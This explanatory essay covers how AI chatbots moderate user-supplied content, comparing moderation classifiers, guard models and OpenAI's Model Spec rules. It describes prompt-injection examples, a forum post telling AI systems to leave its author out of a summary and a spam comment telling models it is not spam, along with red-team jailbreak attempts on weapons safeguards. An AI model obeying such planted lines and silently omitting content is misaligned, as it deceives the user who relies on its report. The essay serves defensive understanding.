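# Moderating user-supplied content in AI chatbots, and who is responsible for it

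## What users put into a chatbot and who handles it

Content moderation means deciding what an online service will do with material that may break its rules or the law. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes it on forums and social networks as deciding whether to publish, remove or flag what users post. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also take in material from users, but they reply to it using a large language model, a statistical model that generates text in response to text. The company behind a chatbot therefore has to judge both what users submit and what its own product writes.

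### What goes in

Users type messages to chatbots, but much of what they send existed before the conversation began. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about a million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans, so no researcher read them. About two-thirds of the messages in their "Writing" category asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise rework text that the user had supplied. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, so if the two-thirds share also holds at work, more than a quarter of work messages asked the model to rework existing text. The category does not separate a user's own draft from a colleague's email or a stranger's post. That difference matters for moderation because the person who pastes a threat may be its author, its target or somebody whose job is to deal with it.

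A file can hold far more than a typed message. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT accepts documents, spreadsheets, presentations, saved emails and images, as well as audio on some paid plans. It can sometimes open a ZIP archive and work through the files inside. A single text document can contain up to 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1.5 million English words. ChatGPT can analyze the pictures in a PDF that a user attaches to a chat, but it may skip them if someone has saved the PDF as background knowledge for a custom bot. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* lists similar formats, including e-books.

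OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia makes up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages and is the fastest-growing use of the product, which has more than a billion users. The 7.8% includes requests to make images as well as requests to analyze them.

Some material reaches the model without the user having seen it. A user may ask about a post or web page without pasting its text, and sometimes without giving its address. The model then calls a tool, a separate program that fetches the page and adds its text, written by a third party, to the conversation.

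Users also write characters and custom bots. The largest collection that researchers have studied is on Character.AI, a role-play service that had 18 million characters when Kieserman, Mai and colleagues examined it in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). A creator must supply a name and a greeting and can add a description and a longer definition. The service feeds all of this to a language model, which plays the character. Characters are public unless the creator chooses otherwise, so one person's input can shape the conversations of thousands of strangers.

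### The four parties

The **model provider** is the company that trains or runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. It decides what the model learns to refuse and can add its own instructions to a conversation. The **app developer** is a business that builds a product on a provider's model, such as an online shop with a customer-service chatbot. It writes the chatbot's standing instructions, designs the screen, and decides how much of the exchange appears there. The **user** talks to the chatbot and chooses what to give it, what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

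A **third party** is anyone else the material affects, such as the author of a pasted post or the person in an uploaded photo. Third parties control almost nothing and usually don't know that the conversation took place. OpenAI responds to notices from outsiders as well as reports from its users, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, but people can only complain about material they know about.

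The other parties see different amounts of the same conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, warns that users may be unaware of the app developer's instructions and that app developers may be unaware of OpenAI's. If an app developer and a user want different things, the app developer's instructions prevail, within limits that OpenAI sets. In an app that runs on OpenAI's programming interface, the model cannot tell whether there is a user separate from the app developer. The document also describes the "user" label on messages as "a catch-all for data", so a user's own sentence can reach the model under the same label as a hundred pages written by other people.

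One company or person can also hold two of these roles. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is the model provider and sometimes does the app developer's job too. Someone who writes a character for Character.AI is a user who does part of that job, and Kieserman and colleagues describe such people as an additional layer of authorship. In the Reddit posts they studied, users disagreed about whether to blame the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting when a character behaved badly. Some creators put disclaimers in their greetings to signal that they did not fully control what the character might write. Opinions on Reddit don't settle who should be responsible, but the disagreement is understandable because none of these parties had produced the character's words alone.

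### How this differs from moderating a social network

A post on a social network is finished when it arrives. The network decides whether other people may see it, and those people can then report it. A chatbot conversation usually has no such audience. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) contrasts a service that mediates between people with one that is itself the conversation partner, usually for one person at a time. (Shared chats and public characters are exceptions.)

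A "private" chat is hidden from other users but not from the company. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that hundreds of millions of people confide in systems that feel private but have nothing resembling professional secrecy. OpenAI monitors activity on its services with automated systems and human review. Software has to read the messages first, because ChatGPT's consumer plans alone received about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. Staff may then review what the software has flagged, and can respond with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

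*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules of 14 generative AI products, collected in late 2024, with those of online communities. The two sets of rules forbid much the same things, but the AI products' rules cover what the model generates as well as what the user sends, while a community's rules cover what users post. Communities take down material that is already up, whereas AI products are meant to stop the model from processing a bad request or the user from seeing a bad answer.

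The AI products also made far less use of reports from users. Apart from copyright complaints, only five of the 14 explained how to report problematic output. Better reporting tools would help in some cases, but probably not in the hardest ones, because often the only person who sees a bad reply is the one who asked for it.

Both the user's message and the chatbot's reply need checking, and the results can differ. Someone who pastes a threatening letter and asks how to answer it has sent hostile text for a harmless purpose, and the reply may be harmless too. A harmless message can also get a harmful reply, because users have limited control over what a model generates. Gao and colleagues note that users can get undesired output without intending to. Automatic checks can also flag a good answer. In the guide to its moderation models, OpenAI warns app developers that a refusal can trigger a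 flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses.

The text in a chatbot conversation also has two possible authors. The model writes its replies in response to words from the user, who may have copied them from someone else. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats this as an unusual moderation problem, in which chatbots have to moderate "the content they produce themselves". Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* observes that social media moderation mainly concerns what users may post, while arguments about chatbots center on what the platform tells the user. Whether the law regards the company as the author of that text is a separate question, which remains unsettled in the United States.

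*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that moderation is likely to be significantly more effective for generative AI than for social media, because a company like OpenAI controls both the generation of content and its moderation. Such a company can train its model not to write an insult, whereas a social network cannot stop its users from composing one. But the argument is a conjecture that has not been backed by measurement, and it covers only the model's output. A model provider has no more power over what people paste into a chat than a social network has over what they post, and it gets less help from bystanders. The provider's advantage also shrinks when an app developer offers the chatbot, because the two businesses then share control over the answer.

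### A forum export, and the vocabulary of classification

A volunteer who moderates a forum for parents might upload an export of 200 recent posts to an app and ask it to sort and summarize them. A small business built the app on a model provider's model. Some of the posts are abusive, one has an image attached, and another contains a line telling any AI system that processes the export to leave the post's author out of the summary. Planting text like this to get a model to follow the writer's instructions is called prompt injection.

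The volunteer is the user, and the small business is the app developer. The parents who wrote the posts and the children they write about are third parties, and none of them has any agreement with the app developer. The request is the only part of the uploaded text that the volunteer wrote.

The request is realistic. Online communities have long relied on volunteers, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) examines "policy-as-prompt", a practice in which people write their moderation rules as plain-language instructions and a language model helps apply them. According to the paper, AI might ease the burden on moderators' time and mental health, but writing prompts is not enough for meaningful community governance. The volunteer in this example asks for less than that, since she only wants the posts in order and will decide herself what to do about them.

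Before the model answers her, the export may go through a **moderation classifier**, a model that scores how likely content is to fall into each of several banned or sensitive categories. OpenAI's classifier gives scores from 0 to 1. In the company's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

A **threshold** is the score above which the system flags content. The system flags the film frame at a threshold of 0.8 but might not at 0.95. A **flag** marks content that may break a rule, before any decision about what to do with it. OpenAI likewise tells app developers to treat the scores as input to their own policy rather than as an automatic reason to block.

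Suppose that 20 of the 200 posts really are abusive, and that the classifier flags 25 posts, 15 of which are among those 20. Its performance then breaks down as follows:

| Term | Meaning | In the forum export |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Harmless content that the classifier flags | 10 posts, among them one from a tired mother who writes that she could kill her husband for letting the baby nap until five |
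| False negative | Harmful content that the classifier misses | 5 posts, among them a sneer that "some of us actually feed our children" |
| Recall | The share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are harmful | 15 of 25, or 60% |

Both kinds of error are normal. Anthropic acknowledges on its help page for Claude, which Gao and colleagues quote, that its safety features may make mistakes "through false positives or false negatives".

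Precision and recall are more informative than a single accuracy figure because most content is harmless. In this example the classifier is right about 185 of the 200 posts, or 92.5%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 180, or 90%. Raising one of the two measures also tends to lower the other. If the app developer raises the threshold until the classifier flags only ten posts, all of them abusive, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake is worse. A volunteer who will read the flagged posts anyway would probably accept the false positives.

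All of these figures also depend on whose rules define "abusive", so a percentage for precision or recall means little unless the reader knows who decided which items were harmful. A forum for new parents might forbid sneering at bottle-feeding, which few general-purpose classifiers would flag as harassment, and allow frank descriptions of childbirth that a classifier would score as graphic.

The export goes through a series of checks, though not every app has all of them. The app checks the volunteer's account and the type and size of her file. Hash matching compares the image with digital fingerprints of known illegal files. An input check scores the posts and her request. The model applies its own rules for user-supplied material to the abuse and to the line addressed to AI systems. An output check scores the model's summary. The app developer's software compares the scores with its threshold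 and then shows the summary or holds it back. If something raises a flag, a reviewer at the app developer or the model provider may look at the exchange and decide whether to act against the account or, in a serious case, make a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority. If the volunteer posts the summary on the forum, it comes under the forum's own moderation, which she handles.

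## Automatic checks on what goes in and what comes out

Most of the checks on the volunteer's export depend on moderation classifiers. App developers can call a classifier that a model provider hosts, or download one and run it themselves. Some model providers also run classifiers around their own models, but app developers cannot use those with another provider's models.

### A moderation call, step by step

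An app developer can use OpenAI's classifier, omni-moderation, in two ways. The app can send text or an image to the moderation endpoint, an address on OpenAI's servers that returns scores without generating an answer. Or it can ask for moderation in the same request that asks the model for an answer, and get back the answer with scores for both the input and the output. According to OpenAI's current guide, the endpoint is free and takes images of up to 20 MB. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the classifier as a model based on GPT-4o.

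The classifier scores content in 13 categories, which fall into six groups: harassment, hate, illicit conduct, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each group includes at least one narrower category, such as threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm or sexual content involving minors. For each category, the classifier gives the app a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no mark. It also gives one overall flag, which is true if it rates the content as potentially harmful.

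A score measures the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the content. An unmistakable playground scuffle can score higher for violence than an ambiguous death threat. OpenAI calibrated the scores in 2024 to better reflect the probability of a violation. If the calibration is accurate, about 70 of every 100 items that score 0.7 break OpenAI's rule.

The model generates its answer normally even if the input is flagged, and the app developer has to write the code that decides what happens next. The app might show the answer, hold it for a person to review, replace it with a message or restrict the account. The developer also has to handle moderation failures. A moderation step that cannot finish returns an error instead of scores, and an app that only looks for flags could treat that error as a clean result.

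The guide lists several limits that are easy to miss:

- Seven of the 13 categories cover text only: both harassment categories, both hate categories, both illicit categories and sexual content involving minors. An image without text gets a score of 0 in all seven, which means that the classifier did not assess it for them. A separate field shows whether each score applies to text, images or both.
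- The classifier does not handle audio, so an app that accepts voice messages would have to transcribe them first.
- When the model uses a tool, moderation covers what the model sends to the tool and what the tool returns, as long as these appear in the conversation. It does not cover the tool's name, its description or the schemas that define the format of the data. A web page that the model fetches therefore gets a score, but the text that explains the tool to the model does not.
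- Because refusals can trigger flags too, an app that hides every flagged answer will hide some refusals.
- OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier, so thresholds that an app developer has set on the scores may need recalibration. In practice that means keeping a set of labeled examples and running them again after each update.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) was published in June 2026 but reports accuracy tests from September 2024, on text only. It gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of violations in the test set. Omni-moderation scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.673 for instructions for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Some of that spread may come from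 how common each kind of content was in the test data. Still, an app developer who cares most about threats should not assume that the model detects them as well as it detects sexual content.

### Judging the request, the reply or both

An input check runs before the model answers, so blocking a request saves the computation needed to generate a reply. The user's message may also contain evidence that the reply does not. For example, one of OpenAI's categories covers people who express an intention to harm themselves, and a careful, kind reply to such a message might show no sign of that intention. But an input check cannot take account of how the model would have answered. Many worrying questions get a harmless reply, so blocking them does not prevent any harm.

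An output check examines the chatbot's actual answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent question. But if it examines only the answer, it can miss harm that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, about twice that much should do it" is harmless if the user asked about flour but dangerous if they asked about sleeping pills.

Alibaba's Qwen team found in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that people who build test sets disagree more about requests than about replies. The team suspects that some builders let borderline requests through because they assume the model will answer safely, while others want to stop those requests before they reach the model. Both policies are defensible, but the first works only if something checks the reply.

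A classifier can also judge the exchange as a whole. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the request, then repeatedly reassesses it together with the reply as the reply is written. Recruited testers tried to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 2 serious failures in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair, about half the rate. That comparison rests on only 15 failures, and the two systems protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this affected the result much. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run, because it applied a larger model to the output.

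### Streaming and delay

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing words on the screen as the model generates them. A check on the complete reply cannot start until the model has finished. If a reply takes 15 seconds to generate and the app waits for the check, the user looks at an empty screen for 15 seconds, plus a fraction of a second for the check itself. If the app doesn't wait, the user has read most of the reply before the scores arrive and the app can delete it. Developers who use OpenAI's combined request face this choice, because it returns scores only once the full output is available.

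Some classifiers score the reply while the model is still generating it. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team describes it as modestly less accurate than the version for complete text. *PGuard* (2026) describes a system that produces a score every 10 tokens. An app can then cut a reply off soon after it turns harmful, though the user may have seen the start.

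Frequent scoring also creates more opportunities for error. The streaming systems that *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares count a reply as unsafe if they trigger at any point, so a longer harmless reply is more likely to be flagged by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues used a running average of recent scores to keep one odd word from stopping a reply. They also changed the training, because a harmful reply often has a harmless opening, and ordinary training on whole conversations would push the classifier to treat that opening as suspicious. Their method gives little weight to the parts that the classifier already considers harmless and a lot of weight to confident alarms, so it penalizes confident false alarms heavily.

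### Hosted classifiers with fixed categories

OpenAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft offer classifiers with categories they have already defined. This kind is the easiest to adopt, but the three services detect different types of content.

Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists 11 categories, including personal information and requests for tailored medical, financial or legal advice, none of which OpenAI's classifier covers. A bank might care more about those than about violence. Developers can collect the scores and decide what to do with them, as with OpenAI, or use "guardrails" that block a request before it reaches the model. They set a threshold for each category, and the app gets an error message when a score crosses it. They can also choose whether to block a request if the moderation service fails. These guardrails check only input, so developers who want replies checked have to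 call the service separately.

Microsoft runs its Azure filter on both prompts and replies, and rates each as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. These ratings measure severity, so a slur quoted in a research paper ranks as low, while propaganda that calls for violence against a group ranks as high. The safe level covers figures of speech, such as Microsoft's example "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" The filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper.

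Mistral AI chose its default thresholds using an internal test set and gives no accuracy figures in the guide. Microsoft names eight languages in which it trained and tested its text filters, and tells customers to do their own testing.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify conversations. Usually, anyone can download its weights. Later guard models followed the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard series, which began in 2023. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3 as a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned for moderation. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images.

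Researchers usually compare guard models by F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum). In the forum example, precision of 60% and recall of 75% give an F1 of 67%. The Qwen team measured an average F1 of 79.4% for Llama Guard 3, 75.9% for Llama Guard 4 and 90.0% for the largest Qwen3Guard model (8 billion parameters) on seven English test sets of requests. The figures for replies were 70.7%, 67.5% and 83.9%.

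Qwen3Guard's average somewhat overstates its performance because it uses whichever of the model's two modes did better on each test set. The model sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and an app developer chooses whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To create the middle label, the team trained some models to be lenient and others to be severe, and marked the items on which they disagreed. On a set of requests that OpenAI published, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% in loose mode and 68.8% in strict mode. On another set, called Aegis, it scored 76.0% in loose mode and 91.4% in strict mode. The scores differ between modes because they depend on how well the model's strictness matches the rules used to label the data.

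*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection, presents a guard model that scores 14 categories and generates no text. The model takes earlier turns into account, so its score for a reply also reflects the request. On Reflection's own benchmark, it reached an F1 of 88.8% on requests and 89.0% on replies. The seven open models in the comparison scored lower and used roughly 2 to 14 times as much computation per item.

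A further comparison measured how much each model would catch if it could flag no more than 5% of harmless items, which is closer to what a team with a few reviewers needs to know. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that had almost tied with Iris on F1 for requests, caught only 46.6% of them. Models that reason before they answer tend to produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also discards many true violations.

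This is good evidence that F1 alone is a poor guide to buying a classifier. It is weaker evidence that Iris is the best one, because Reflection built the benchmark around its own policy. Iris was trained on that policy, while most of its rivals were given it in a prompt and Qwen3Guard could not use it at all. Many of the training labels also came from a panel of language models, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. Many models now score above 95% on several public benchmarks, so those tests no longer separate good classifiers from very good ones.

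### Models that read a written policy

Changing the rules of a fixed-category classifier means retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead works from a policy that the app developer writes in ordinary language. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the model reasons about the content under that policy before labeling it, and that the developer can read this reasoning. The model comes in two sizes, handles only text, and has three settings for how much it reasons. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, partly because updating a policy is faster than retraining a classifier.

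The full report, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, lists an F1 of 82.9% for the smaller model on OpenAI's public moderation data and 79.9% on ToxicChat, another public test set. The larger model did no better on either. Tests with several policies are much harder. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal multi-policy benchmark, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

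OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. Maginative reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* therefore recommends this kind of model for nuanced subjects, for app developers who lack examples to train on, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than a fast answer.

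Mistral AI has tried to keep the flexibility and drop the reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, reduce moderation to one yes-or-no question about a piece of content, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model never writes out an answer. The system takes the strength of its tendency to answer "yes" (z_yes) and "no" (z_no), and turns them into a score:

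score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and, according to Mistral AI, runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Its average F1 on public text benchmarks was 84.9%, the same as the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters. Another test used generated pairs of harmful texts from neighboring categories to check whether the models followed the question. A classifier asked about physical violence had to answer yes for a text about an assault and no for one about a kidnapping. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%, so reasoning seems to help slightly when the rule is unusual.

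### An independent comparison

Most of these figures come from companies testing their own products. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who do not sell a guardrail, tested systems in *BELLS-O* on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies. They left out borderline cases. The table gives their averages over five runs for some of the systems.

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Seconds per request |
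|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 |

Omni-moderation's totals are low partly because OpenAI's list has no category for privacy or manipulation. It caught 95% of requests about physical harm and 95% of those about harm to minors, but 46% of those about invading someone's privacy and 38% of those about scams and manipulation. An app developer who needs only the listed categories would get better results than the totals suggest.

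The near-perfect scores on harmless content should also be read with caution. With 300 harmless items, a measured error rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and the test included only items that nobody would dispute were harmless. Real conversations contain far more jokes, quotations and fiction. This probably helps explain why Qwen3Guard does so well here but trails Iris by more than 10 F1 points on Reflection's benchmark.

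General-purpose models do well as moderators, but they are slow and sensitive to wording. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests moderation across several kinds of media, places two of them in its top three, though it warns that a model can earn a high safety score by flagging almost everything. When Waibl and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a longer, more policy-like instruction, its accuracy on the requests fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while the same change raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5% to 84.5%.

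### A cheap check first

Anthropic has published figures on how often its Constitutional Classifiers interrupt ordinary users, which app developers cannot learn from benchmarks. It trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. It also raised computing costs by about 23%, which is a large increase given that the check finds nothing in nearly every conversation.

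The 2026 successor saves money by examining most traffic only lightly. Its first stage is a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability. The model already computes these activations to write its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic can set the first stage to be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse requests itself.

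Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done without letting it act. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts.

The paper's comparison of the 0.05% with the first version's 0.38% overstates what the new design achieved. The same team's later version of the old two-classifier system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036%. The clearer gain is in computation, since the new system needs 3.5% as much as that later version. If the later version also added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%, though this is a rough estimate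 because the two papers' measurements come from different setups.

These refusal rates cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. A classifier that also looked for harassment, sexual content and self-harm would process many more borderline cases and almost certainly flag more content. The two-stage arrangement is not specific to weapons. OpenAI uses a similar one for biology, in which a fast first classifier decides only whether the content is about biology.

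### The forum export, checked twice

Suppose the app in the forum example uses OpenAI's combined request. The volunteer's instruction and all 200 posts go in together, and one set of scores comes back for the whole input. Because 20 of the posts are abusive, the input will probably be flagged for harassment, but the flag does not show which posts caused it. If the app blocks flagged input, the abusive posts the volunteer needs to moderate will prevent her from getting a summary. A Mistral guardrail with a low threshold would have the same effect.

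The app developer would do better to send the posts to the endpoint separately and show the volunteer the flags as labels. She would then see the 25 flags from the earlier example, including the one on the tired mother's joke about her husband. The sneer about people who "actually feed our children" would still not be flagged, but a policy-reading model could look for it if she wrote down the forum's rule. At half a second per post, checking all 200 one after another would take under two minutes, which is acceptable for a report she reads once a day.

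Before sending the attached image to this endpoint, the app has to run a dedicated check for child sexual abuse material, because OpenAI tells app developers never to send suspected material of that kind there. If the image is a screenshot of a threatening message and the app sends it without text, the endpoint gives it a harassment score of 0.

None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers the line that tells AI systems to leave out a post's author. Microsoft has an optional detector for instructions that third parties hide in documents, but it works only if the app developer marks where the document begins and ends. The marks matter because "leave this person out" would be a normal instruction if the volunteer had written it.

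The output check then scores the summary. If the summary quotes the worst posts, the check may flag it for harassment, even though the volunteer asked to see them. If the summary instead says that several posts insult another member's parenting, it will probably pass. A check on the whole exchange would at least have the context to recognize that the posts were being quoted.

The summary will also pass if the model has followed the planted line. It would leave out one author but otherwise be polite and accurate, so a classifier that looks for harmful content would find nothing to flag. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the names in the export with the names in the summary would help more here than a better classifier.

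## How the model itself treats material it is given

If the input check lets the forum export through, the model must decide whether it may work on abusive posts at all, and whether to obey the instruction to AI systems in one post. It can get one decision right and the other wrong. It might refuse the whole export because some posts are vile, or it might summarize everything else well but leave out one author because that author's post told it to, without telling the volunteer.

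OpenAI's Model Spec has rules for both. The version of October 27, 2025 sets them out at length, and OpenAI published a revised version on October 29, 2026. The company's models do not fully follow either version. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually aims the document up to three months ahead of its current models. The Spec covers only the model, so a separate classifier may still block an answer that the rules allow.

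### What the model may produce

The 2025 version sorts disallowed content into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, even if the user supplied it |
| Restricted | Detailed, usable steps for causing harm, and sensitive personal data, among other things | Only when transforming text that the user supplied |
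| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, hateful content, extremist propaganda | In suitable contexts, such as education, medicine or history, or when transforming text that the user supplied |

The model should not provide restricted content, even for a good purpose. If a historian asks for the quantities and temperatures in a methamphetamine recipe, the model should withhold them, but it may describe the drug in general terms and explain its dangers. The rules for sensitive content are less strict. If a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of the harm, the model may quote a line only if it labels the line as propaganda and criticizes it.

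The model has the most leeway with ordinary insults. A user can explicitly switch off the default rule against abuse, so if a short, balding professor asks to be roasted, the model should agree. It should not write taunts about a schoolmate's sexuality, no matter who asks.

OpenAI does not allow its model to transform sexual content involving minors in any way. The model can still discuss abuse in non-graphic educational terms, and can respond to someone who describes their own abuse without graphic detail. But on a plain reading, the rule would stop it from translating a graphic witness statement for a lawyer. Any rule that users can't argue their way around has this drawback.

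### The transformation exception

OpenAI disallows the same content whether or not it is disguised. If the model may not write a bomb recipe in English, it may not write one backwards, in cipher or in Finnish. Under the transformation exception, a Finnish translation is acceptable only when the user supplies the original.

The exception applies to limited requests to transform or analyze text that the user has directly provided. OpenAI's list includes translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. In one of the company's examples, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal locally and where to get it, and the model should just give the German sentence.

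If a user uploads a PDF of an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with each person's name, class year and phone number, the model should produce it. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. But if a user asks the model to find the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's employees, it should decline, even if those details have leaked online. The alumni may object as much as the employees would, but the user who asked for the spreadsheet already had their data.

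Several conditions keep the exception narrow:

- The model may use only what is in the user's material. It must not add disallowed content, refine dangerous details or guess at missing parts.
- It must not clarify or correct instructions that are meant for something harmful or illegal.
- The user has to supply the content itself. A link, a title or a reference is not enough, because someone who knows the name of a bomb manual does not necessarily have the manual.
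- The exception covers information and not actions. The model may not do something forbidden on the grounds that it is only "translating" a user's text into practice.
- It lifts only the rules on restricted and sensitive content. If another rule forbids the answer, that rule still applies.

The last condition matters most when users reveal what they are planning. Under a separate rule, the model should refuse to help someone who indicates an illegal purpose, even with information it would otherwise give. OpenAI's example is a request for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-meter radius. The model may calculate it for a user who merely asks, but not for one who wants to know how much explosive to buy.

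### Whether the added risk is small

OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that transforming text a user already has adds little danger. Many simpler tools can also translate, spell-check and encode text. The company weighs this small risk against a long list of legitimate uses, including content moderation and annotation.

The argument is incomplete because harm often depends not only on what the user has, but also on who else can read the text and how much work it takes to use it. Translating a threat into the victim's language makes it more frightening. Converting a directory into a spreadsheet can save a scammer a week of retyping and make it ready for a mass mailing. A summary can reduce 300 pages of extremist literature to the two that somebody wants to act on.

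OpenAI argues that other tools would do the same job anyway, that the model may not improve the dangerous part, and that the company can take precautions outside the model. These include blocking particular requests, watching for unusual activity and responding to reports of unauthorized content. OpenAI places them outside the model because the model often lacks the context to tell whether a user is misusing someone's material.

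The point about other tools is convincing for a sentence or a letter, but less so for work that requires reading and selection, where language models differ most from a spell-checker. The ban on improvement is also harder to apply than it looks. The model may correct grammar but may not fix errors in harmful instructions. When such instructions are badly translated, correcting the grammar may be enough to make them work, so a careful model would have to leave the confusing sentences unchanged.

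The precautions outside the model matter because OpenAI gives the model little room to be suspicious of users. OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask what the user intends in order to decide whether to refuse. So a user who asks for a threat to be translated, without mentioning that they plan to send it, will probably get the translation.

The person most likely to need a threat translated is the one who received it. She cannot explain that it is a threat, or offer any assurance about its contents, until she knows what it says. A stricter rule would fail her and, for much the same reason, moderators. OpenAI's reasoning holds up well for abusive messages. It is weakest for technical instructions, because a translation can let a new group of readers do something they could not do before, and the people who would be hurt have no part in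 the conversation.

### When the material contains instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form. The app developer's directions, the user's question and the contents of a web page all reach it as text. Labels on the messages help, but the "user" label covers text from various sources, so it doesn't reliably identify who is speaking.

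OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in an order it calls the chain of command. The Spec's fixed rules rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules and messages, the app developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Quoted text, file attachments, images, audio and tool outputs have no authority, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information about the material.

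The model's own earlier messages have no authority either. This is sensible, because an app developer can insert messages that look like the model's but aren't.

To decide what to do, the model first collects possible instructions from the Spec and the unquoted text of messages. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. The model does not count an order inside a quoted post as an instruction unless somebody with authority has told it to follow that order. This holds even if the order is written in capital letters or comes with a claim that thousands of people will die if the model disobeys.

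OpenAI illustrates the rule with a spam filter. An app developer asks the model to answer yes or no to whether a comment on a blog post is likely to be spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency called PUGCOIN, then tells any language model reading it that the comment is highly relevant and definitely not spam. The correct answer is yes, and the model can reach it by treating the message to language models as part of the comment, and so as good evidence of spam, without having to ignore it.

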